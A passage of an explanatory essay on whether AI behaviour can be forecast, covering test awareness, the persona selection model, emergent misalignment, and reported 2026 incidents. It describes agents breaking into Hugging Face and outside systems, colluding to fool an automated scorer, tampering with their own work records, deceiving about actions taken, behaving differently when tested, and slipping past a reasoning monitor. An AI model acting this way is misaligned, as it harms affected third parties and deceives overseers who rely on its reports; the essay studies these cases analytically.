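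Outsiders can't normally see a company's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase given that the data was years old. This result applies to chat, not to agents that carry out long tasks.

A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. To forecast such rare events, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in 10^8 among 100 queries and one in 10^4 among 1,000. If the exponent halves again with every tenfold increase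 in queries, the highest probability will be one in 10^2 among 10,000 queries and one in ten among 100,000. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect a regular pattern of this sort.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar test, in which estimates from 30% of a pool of 7,725 queries reliably approximated the risk from the worst queries in the rest. The methods can therefore predict from a small set of queries to a much larger one, but in both studies the two sets came from the same source, so neither shows whether the predictions hold when the later queries are of a different kind.

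### When a model recognises a test

A driver who slows down for speed cameras will look careful to anyone who judges him by the cameras. AI models, too, increasingly notice when they are being watched. Nolan (October 2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and that it had told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

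The effect on measured rates can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability r when it takes a situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

(1 − q) × r.

If r is 5% and q is 90%, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in use. If the model recognises every test, they will measure zero whatever r is. In terms of Bellot and colleagues' theorem, nobody has then observed the agent under the condition that matters, so the unseen share is 100% and we can rule out nothing from the record. But a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, so recognition alone does not show that the measured rate is wrong.

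OpenAI's recent models show how hard this is to judge. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it recognised tests more often than its predecessor. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way, according to the AI publication Transformer. OpenAI cautions in its technical report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

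The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's system card for the model, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a bad sign if the tests are becoming easier to recognise. That is reasonable, but the scores would also stay level if the model behaved about as well as before whether or not it suspected a test, and these tests can't distinguish between the two explanations. The same doubt applies to Gray Swan's 0.8%, which is a rate for the same model on scenarios written for testing.

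Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and many of those came from users who were trying the model out or doing schoolwork. For conversations that the researchers restarted from real ones, the rate was much closer to that of real use.

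This is harder for agents, which read files, send messages and change things. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the replies from the agent's tools. They gave it the original conversation, the relevant code, past replies from the same tools and read-only access to some services. A language model acting as judge then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. It was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of this help, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time.

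When a model may suspect it is being tested, bad results are much more reliable evidence than good ones, because a model that cheats under that suspicion has still cheated. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI dropped that model, due in October 2026, after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessors. The model was not honest about which actions it had taken, and it used outside tools without asking for permission.

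The assumption that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave like GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong. The same assumption had worked quite well from one GPT-5 model to the next, so past success with such forecasts does not guarantee that the next one will be right. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the deception, and reward the correct behaviour in further training. If that works, it will be because of changes OpenAI makes between versions, which a record of the old model's behaviour could not include.

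## Predicting from how the system was made

The developers of a language model choose the text it learns from and which replies to reward or penalise, and they know what they changed between versions. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an octopus, and the scientists in *Solaris* have nothing like it for the ocean.

Knowing how a system was trained helps predict its behaviour only if we know what effects the training has. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how a model carries what it has learned into new situations, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, forecasters have to rely on rougher accounts. One is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026 and credit to several earlier writers.

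### How a network comes to play an assistant

The account has four steps:

1. Pre-training teaches a network to imitate the characters in the documents it learns from, who include real people, people in novels, and both real and fictional AI systems.
2. Developers then give the network a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". The network continues it as it would continue a play, with whatever such a character would probably say. This already makes a crude AI assistant, before any further training.
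3. Post-training refines the character's temper, beliefs and goals, but does not build a new agent from nothing.
4. Users therefore deal mainly with the Assistant, and a forecaster can predict much of what it will do from its character.

Marks and his co-authors think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader can predict what Hamlet will do without a theory of what Shakespeare wanted. This gives forecasters the starting point they lacked for applying the intentional stance to AI. Dennett's explorers could infer from natural selection what a strange creature probably needs. On this account, a forecaster can infer from the training text and the post-training what sort of character the Assistant probably is.

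The theory doesn't imply that AI systems will be safe, because human writing is full of murderers and frauds. It predicts that when AI systems behave dangerously, the causes will look familiar, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, rather than unpredictable alien drives. For example, a network that gives the Assistant human traits may also give it the belief that it deserves consideration, and then a grudge about how people have treated it. Marks and colleagues think this could lead an assistant to sabotage its developer out of revenge, whether or not the assistant is conscious. That would be hostility in the strict sense. (B) predicts hostility because AI is so hard to understand, but under this theory the most likely source of hostility is what AI has learned from people.

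The Assistant is an AI, so the network also draws on the AI characters it has read about, including the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and his co-authors cite an experiment by Tice and others, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. If this holds for the largest models, the films that Olivier mentions may express a fear and also give AI systems hostile characters to imitate.

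### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The best evidence for the theory comes from training that had much wider effects than expected. In 2025, Betley and others trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with code that an attacker could exploit. The model then began to say, in conversations unrelated to programming, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

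A forecaster using the persona selection model looks at each training example and asks what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips a security hole into a program that a stranger asked for is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may well be malicious. Training on such examples therefore makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general, whereas someone who thinks of training as drilling a habit would expect only bad code. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the nineteenth century. This example involves no malice, which suggests that the effect applies to character in general.

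Probability theory shows how a few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose that the odds are 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would plant a hole in half of all answers, and a well-meaning one would leave a hole in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so after n such answers they are

(1/99) × 10^n.

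The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 9% after one answer, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user instead asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the probability stays at 1% however many examples the training includes.

Researchers found something like this when they trained a model on the same insecure code but reworded the requests to ask for insecure code. The model did not become broadly malicious. Drilled habit is a poor explanation for the difference, since the code was the same in both cases. Developers now use this method, called inoculation prompting, to keep bad behavior learned in one task from spreading to others. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, rather than for actual bullying, which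 teaches the child to be a bully.

The calculation also exposes a weakness in the persona selection model, which could have explained a different result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from hurried or badly taught programmers, who far outnumber malicious ones. If the network had inferred that the Assistant was hurried or badly taught, it would have become a poor programmer with good intentions. A defender can fairly answer that the training examples looked deliberate, because nothing in the requests called for a security flaw, but this answer relies on knowing the result. The theory would be more credible if its supporters recorded their predictions about a new kind of training before anyone tried it.

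Humans do not learn like this. A student who has to write insecure code for a month will not start wishing for world domination, because she already knows who she is and learns nothing new about herself from the exercise. The network's version of the Assistant is much less settled, so an odd lesson can change its whole character, though the traits that appear are still human ones.

A model can also pick up a behaviour from a description of it. Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and others trained a model on documents stating that it adds a particular kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these annotations when it had reason to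 think that someone was evaluating it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because a model could in principle learn to behave differently under observation by reading that it does.

The theory also fits some odd behaviour that nobody seems to have trained for. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing a Pokémon game, and its decisions seemed to get worse at those moments, as a frightened player's would. Its emotional words apparently predicted its actions in this case, but a forecaster can't assume that this holds for models in general, as it does for people.

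### What researchers found inside

If post-training selects a character that the network had already learned to represent, traces of that character should exist in the network before post-training. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders built for a pre-trained model usually still work on the same model after post-training, so most of its concepts seem to survive.

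Wang and others (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious. Of the several features that had become more active, one they named the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the bad behaviour. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pre-training text, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned.

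In the same year, Chen and others found directions in models' internal states for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Pushing a model along one of these directions produced the trait. Training could also move a model along them, as could instructions or examples in the prompt. An engineer who monitored the "evil" direction during training might therefore get a warning before the model had done anything wrong.

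Lu and others found a scale they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful professional types of people, and a model pushed toward the other end seems to stop identifying as an AI assistant. The scale is already present before post-training. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model away from the Assistant end and make it behave less like an assistant. Predictions based on the Assistant's character are likely to fail in those conversations.

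Marks and his co-authors admit that what they call the streetlight effect may make their theory look stronger than it is. Features that come from human text may be easier to interpret than features that form during post-training, and in that case researchers will mostly find what is familiar. The search for concepts that no human has runs into the same difficulty. Some features exist only after post-training. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, and such features often have to do with refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. Even a small share of features could matter a great deal, and nobody has established whether these ones extend the Assistant's character or belong to something else.

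### Whether the Assistant is the only agent

In one popular picture, the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster, and the Assistant is a mask that it wears for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues explain this with the example of an actor playing Hamlet, who could choose to have the prince demand higher wages for actors. Someone who understood only Hamlet would not predict that. If the picture were true, the monster could override the character at any time, so knowing that the Assistant is kind would not help us much to predict what the system would do in an extreme situation, and (A) would be much closer to the truth.

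The opposite view is that the network is something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. If this is right, anyone who fully understands the Assistant would rarely be surprised by what the system does, except when the network makes mistakes in portraying it.

One of the positions in between is a problem even for a forecaster who thinks the network contains no monster. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever somebody mentions those Olympics. Bob really doesn't know, so the system would mislead its users even though none of its characters is dishonest, and an investigator searching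 for a lying character wouldn't find one.

The evidence so far doesn't decide between these pictures. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, outside the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a network fresh from pre-training might, and revealed no hidden personality. This counts against the picture of a monster with steady aims of its own.

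In another experiment, researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, ask for either a harmless probability calculation or a program for poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, while the pre-trained network behind the model usually gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences affected the result even though the model was writing the user's message. This would happen if a separate agent behind the Assistant shared its preferences, or if the Assistant's character affected everything the network writes.

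Marks and his co-authors think that training will tend to reuse characters the network already knows, because that is easier than building a new agent. Evolution similarly turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They accept, however, that networks trained without human text have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through rewards alone, and whatever drives those networks can't have come from a human character. The theory may become less accurate as developers rely more on rewards. The researchers have only an impression to go on, but they think the theory predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

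### What hard training can do to a good character

Pachocki, who warned against assuming that AI extends human principles as a person would, finds a weakness in each of the main methods developers use. Some developers reward a model for following written principles while it works on its tasks. Pachocki thinks this works well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Others, including those who build on personas, try to draw out the better part of what the model learned from human writing. Pachocki objects that such a character may not survive training on very hard objectives.

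For example, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task that is almost impossible within the rules. In 95 of them it keeps to the rules and fails. In the other five it justifies a shortcut ("this file is probably meant for me") and succeeds. If developers reward only success, training reinforces those five attempts, including the excuses. After many rounds, the agent may still write like a considerate assistant but always conclude that it is allowed to do whatever works. Pachocki describes this as reasoning in a motivated way.

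OpenAI's main safeguard is to monitor a model's written reasoning without rewarding or penalising it, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix private reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

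Pachocki disagrees with Marks and colleagues less than the title *An Alien Mind* suggests. Motivated reasoning is a common human fault, and a model can show it without having an alien mind beneath its human-like character. The two sides differ over how long a character drawn from human text will last when developers train the model hard for results. Marks and colleagues concede that more training may change how well it lasts, and Pachocki proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates.

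### Mistakes that people don't make

Even a system with a perfectly stable character could be hard to predict, because its performance may be inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each was asked repeatedly. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, those five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

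Chance explains part of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). People also make mistakes on simple, repetitive tasks such as counting mugs. The exam shows that a model can have an ability and fail to use it in a way that is hard to predict from watching people. It doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once and the failure looked absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

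Marks and colleagues explain such errors by comparing the network to a novelist. If a scientist in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be competent but not known the right temperature. In the same way, a network may be trying to portray a careful Assistant but lack the ability. The researchers offer a similar explanation for strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. No character would find gibberish persuasive, and they compare its effect to getting the author drunk, which makes the character behave differently.

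If they are right, the Assistant's character helps to predict what it will try to do, but not whether it will succeed. An honest travel program may still misread the date in a picture of a ticket and book the wrong day. Someone who wants to know how often this happens has to count the errors, and people with bad intentions can search for nonsense inputs that make the program fail.

### The break-ins of 2026

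In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These are the most serious cases available for comparing the two views with what agents did.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and some 700 of these took part in the attack.

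They already had a method for working out the answer to any exercise, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer improperly. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI did not use a scorer of that kind, and submitting the answers would have been enough.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, 66 had a wider interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These counts are rough. The investigators had no time to check them carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators also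 noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

In September, Anthropic published its own assessment of four cases in which misconfigured tests let Claude models reach real systems. The table shows what each model did.

| Model | What it made of its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept writing that everything was a simulation | Published harmful software that 15 outside computers installed, then used a password that one of them leaked |
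| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

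A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Nobody publicly foresaw these particular events, though parts of them were foreseeable. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same faults in earlier reports on its models, including one that talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise. Its tests before release gave no warning of anything this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the rules. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages during training since May. On July 6, after a security problem, the company moved to a fresh copy of the system the agents were using to exchange them, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments the next day, and by the evening of July 8 agents were exchanging messages again. Anyone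 who knew about the earlier messages could have predicted that they would resume, but not which agent would write first.

The persona selection model did only moderately well. It predicts familiar causes, but its examples were drawn from villains, and the agents' actual motive was much less grand. Wijk and colleagues do not list ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment among the motives, and the agents behaved more like students who band together to cheat on an exam. A forecast of "something familiar" also fits many different outcomes.

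In hindsight, most of the agents' behaviour was easy to understand. They made promises to each other, put pressure on those who hesitated, and apologised for false alarms. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the information would help the others. One reluctant agent decided that fairness required it to keep its word.

Oddly, the agents had little to gain by cheating. A student who cheats gets a degree, but an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a pass brings it nothing it could use later. Plausibly, training on hard tasks supplied the goal, as Pachocki would expect, and the promises and appeals to fairness came from human writing. The investigation can't confirm this because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, though one researcher did point out that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases.

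The behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 also looks familiar up to a point, because people who have committed themselves to a bad plan explain away evidence in much the same way. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the investigators described its answer as a private note. When it conceded some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

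Other results are harder to match with human behavior. The investigators replayed the incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three steps of its own work came in between. A trainee given the same rule by a supervisor would normally remember it for longer. A program that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and recklessness in models' written reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

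Pachocki thinks that recent incidents involving another company's model were probably an example of hard training distorting a good character. Anthropic's evidence for this is mixed. It found the same biased reasoning in its training records, but cases did not become more common as training went on, so the training does not seem to reward it directly. The company could not identify a single root cause. More training on good conduct reduced the fault, and in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful step about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

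Even with full access to the records, Anthropic did not get its explanation right at first. In July it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought the model's reasoning had been slanted towards that conclusion.

None of this looks like hostility in the strict sense, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. "Indifference" does not quite fit the Claude models either. When the investigators added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the harmful software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped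 on its own, though it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the same stretch. These models gave some weight to the people affected, but not enough to check before acting.

The OpenAI agents' conduct was worse. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Wherever the investigators could read the reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, and none of the agents wrote of hiding anything from people. But the same tricks would deceive a human reader just as well. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler tampering, and they did not examine whether these agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

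## From not knowing to a probability of hostility

Investigators of the 2026 break-ins could judge the agents' motives because they had records. Inference (B), from unpredictability to hostility, must be made without records, so it needs a rule that turns ignorance into a probability.

The best-known rule of this kind is the principle of indifference, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to think one is more likely than another. If we know only that a die has six faces, each face gets 1/6. If we know nothing about how a mind will treat people, we might list three possibilities (friendly, indifferent and hostile) and give hostility 1/3.

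Most people would refuse to get into a taxi if there were a one-in-three chance that the driver wanted to hurt them. The rule gives the same probability of hostility for any creature we know nothing about, including an obscure species of beetle, so the rule is worth examining more closely.

### How the list decides the answer

If we give each case equal probability, people with the same knowledge of the mind can get different probabilities of hostility, depending on how they divide up the cases. If we ask only whether the mind will harm people, there are two cases and harm gets 1/2. Splitting hostility into hatred, revenge and cruelty, while leaving friendliness and indifference whole, gives five cases and a probability of 3/5 for hostility. Splitting only friendliness, into four kinds, gives six cases and a probability of 1/6 for hostility.

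The problem also arises with quantities we can measure. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want to know how likely it is that the next cube's side will be under 1 cm. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so if we treat all volumes as equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

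A rate of harm has the same ambiguity. Suppose we know only that an AI system harms somebody in at least one task in 100, and perhaps in all of them. If we spread our belief evenly over the rate, from 0.01 to 1, the probability that it harms somebody in more than half of its tasks is about 51%. But we could just as well spread our belief evenly over the average number of tasks for each harmful one, from 1 to 100. A rate above one half means fewer than two tasks for each harmful one, so the probability is then about 1%.

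Defenders of the principle reply that people have misapplied it. *What makes a probability question well defined part II* explains the physicist E. T. Jaynes's answer, which is to look for changes that leave our information the same, such as swapping two faces of a die, and require that the probabilities stay the same too. If we divided the results into "2" and "not 2" and gave each 1/2, we would have to give every other face 1/2 as well, because our information doesn't distinguish the 2 from the other faces. The six probabilities would then add up to 3. The only consistent probability for each face is 1/6.

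He applied this to a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If we draw a chord in a circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we choose the chord. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle gives neither the size of the circle nor its position, so the answer can't depend on either, which leaves only 1/2. But according to *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space*, the validity of the indifference principle remains undecided, because nobody has proved that a consistent mathematical version of it exists or that none can.

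Even if Jaynes is right, his method requires us to know which possibilities are interchangeable. Friendliness, indifference and hostility are not alike as the faces of a die are, because hostility comes in many degrees while indifference, strictly speaking, is a single point between goodwill and ill will. An example from the philosopher Adam Elga, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is closer to the case of an unknown mind. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should we be that the next object will be toothpaste? We can't list what might be in the bag, so we have no set of possibilities to divide the probability among.

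### For every enemy, a friend

One swap does seem fair. Take any possible mind that wants people harmed, and imagine a second one with the same abilities and beliefs that wants them to do well, just as strongly. If we really know nothing about the mind we are dealing with, we have no reason to think it is the first of these rather than the second. Let w be the weight a mind gives to people's welfare, so that w is negative for a hostile mind, zero for an indifferent one and positive for a friendly one. Swapping w for −w leaves our information as it was, so

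P(w < 0) = P(w > 0) = (1 − P(w = 0)) / 2.

Not knowing how a non-human intelligence will treat people doesn't make hostility more likely than friendliness, so the probability of hostility can't be above 1/2. It may be far lower, because indifference is also possible. If indifference has a probability of 90%, hostility and friendliness have 5% each. We can't work out the probability of indifference from ignorance alone.

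Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, defends similar reasoning about the distant effects of our actions. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to an extra dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her to cross alone. Since each story is as plausible as its counterpart, they cancel out when we compare the two choices. Greaves calls such cases simple. In complex cases, people have reasons on both sides that don't mirror each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* argues that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, the symmetry argument would be undermined too, but (B) would still have no way to get from ignorance to a probability of hostility.

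Developers reward real AI models for being helpful, and those models learned from text about both nurses and murderers. Neither fact has an opposite that is equally likely to be true. The symmetry argument therefore answers (B), which starts from ignorance, but has very little bearing on any actual model. It also concerns only what a mind wants. Whether most goals would lead even an indifferent mind to harm people is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of goals.

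Counting arguments in AI safety use similar reasoning. One concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. It holds that, among the possible models with good training scores, schemers far outnumber non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* parodies this argument. Networks that memorise their training examples and fail on everything else also outnumber networks that learn something general, so by the same reasoning we should expect every network to fail on new examples, which is plainly false. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares spreading probability evenly over an AI's possible goals to Bertrand's puzzle, but accepts that our ignorance is at least a reason to be uncertain about those goals.

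A defender of counting can fairly ask what else someone who had never seen a trained network could have used when they had to say whether it would memorise. That person could have said they didn't know, provided that probability theory can express this.

### A range in place of a number

Olivier's claim that AI's conduct cannot be predicted with any degree of "even probability" amounts to a refusal to give a number. The theory of imprecise probability makes sense of such a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two coins. We have seen the first land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and we have never seen the second land. An ordinary probability of heads would be 1/2 for both, which does not reflect that we know a lot about the first coin and nothing about the second. Under the imprecise theory, the first coin gets 1/2 and the second gets the whole range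 from 0 to 1.

We can picture such a range as a committee whose members each hold an exact probability, with one member for every probability the evidence allows. For a wholly unknown mind, the members' probabilities of hostility run from 0 to 1. The committee expects hostility only if every member gives it a high probability, so here it doesn't. It can't rule hostility out either, and its probabilities of friendliness also run from 0 to 1.

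Taken strictly, this position also makes learning impossible. Suppose for simplicity that the mind must be either friendly or hostile, and that it does something that a friendly mind is ten times as likely to do as a hostile one. A committee member who began with a 50% probability of hostility drops to about 9%, but one who began at 99% drops only to about 91%, and one who began at 99.9% drops to 99%. For any probability between 0 and 1, some member will have arrived at it, so the committee's range is still 0 to 1, and it would stay the same after ten years of kindness or after a massacre. This is called belief inertia.

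The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, did not see this as a serious problem. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state that gives trivial results, and pointed out that people who begin with almost no opinion can still learn. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses a remaining problem for people who think belief should reflect only evidence, which is that ways of escaping inertia seem to rely on something besides evidence. Rinard's answer suits AI well, because anyone who can ask how an AI will treat people already knows at least that people built it.

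### Learning from a record

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a model for someone who begins with almost no opinion. His example was a closed bag of marbles of unknown colours. Suppose we draw a blue one, then green, blue, blue, green and red. How likely is the next to be red? Walley thought the answer should not depend on how we divide up the possible colours, which is exactly where the principle of indifference gets into difficulty. The model, the imprecise Dirichlet model, gives a range:

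lowest probability = a / (n + s)

highest probability = (a + s) / (n + s)

Here n is the number of draws and a is the number of red marbles drawn. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that s works like a number of extra, unseen draws. Counting none of these as red gives the lowest probability, and counting all of them as red gives the highest. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values of s. With s = 2, one red marble in six draws gives a range from 1/8 to 3/8, which Lee also gets in a software exercise based on Walley's example.

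The table applies the model with s = 2 to invented records of how an AI system treated people.

| Acts observed | Hostile acts | Lowest probability that the next is hostile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The last row would be the same whether we put the other 992 acts into one group or twenty. After that many observations, how we list the kinds of act hardly matters, even to someone who wants a single number. Laplace's method adds one imaginary observation of each kind. Before any evidence, it gives hostility a probability of 1/2 if there are two kinds of act and 1/3 if there are three. After 8 hostile acts in 1,000, it gives about 0.9% in both cases.

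The row with no hostile acts in 1,000 warrants more caution. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models (2013)*, a paper about single causes that disable several components together, concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when the count is zero. This is a serious concern here because investigators found no hostility in the strict sense even in the break-ins of 2026. A more cautious forecaster could set s at 20, which would raise the highest probability after 1,000 acts without hostility to about 2%, ten times the figure in the table.

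No value of s makes up for a change in conditions. The assumption behind the model, which Bernard lists, is that past and future cases are random samples from the same population, or at least that their order makes no difference. If the developers update the system in April, the acts recorded in March come from a different population than later acts. An agent that behaves well only while it depends on people would break the assumption in the worst way, because all of its good acts would come first.

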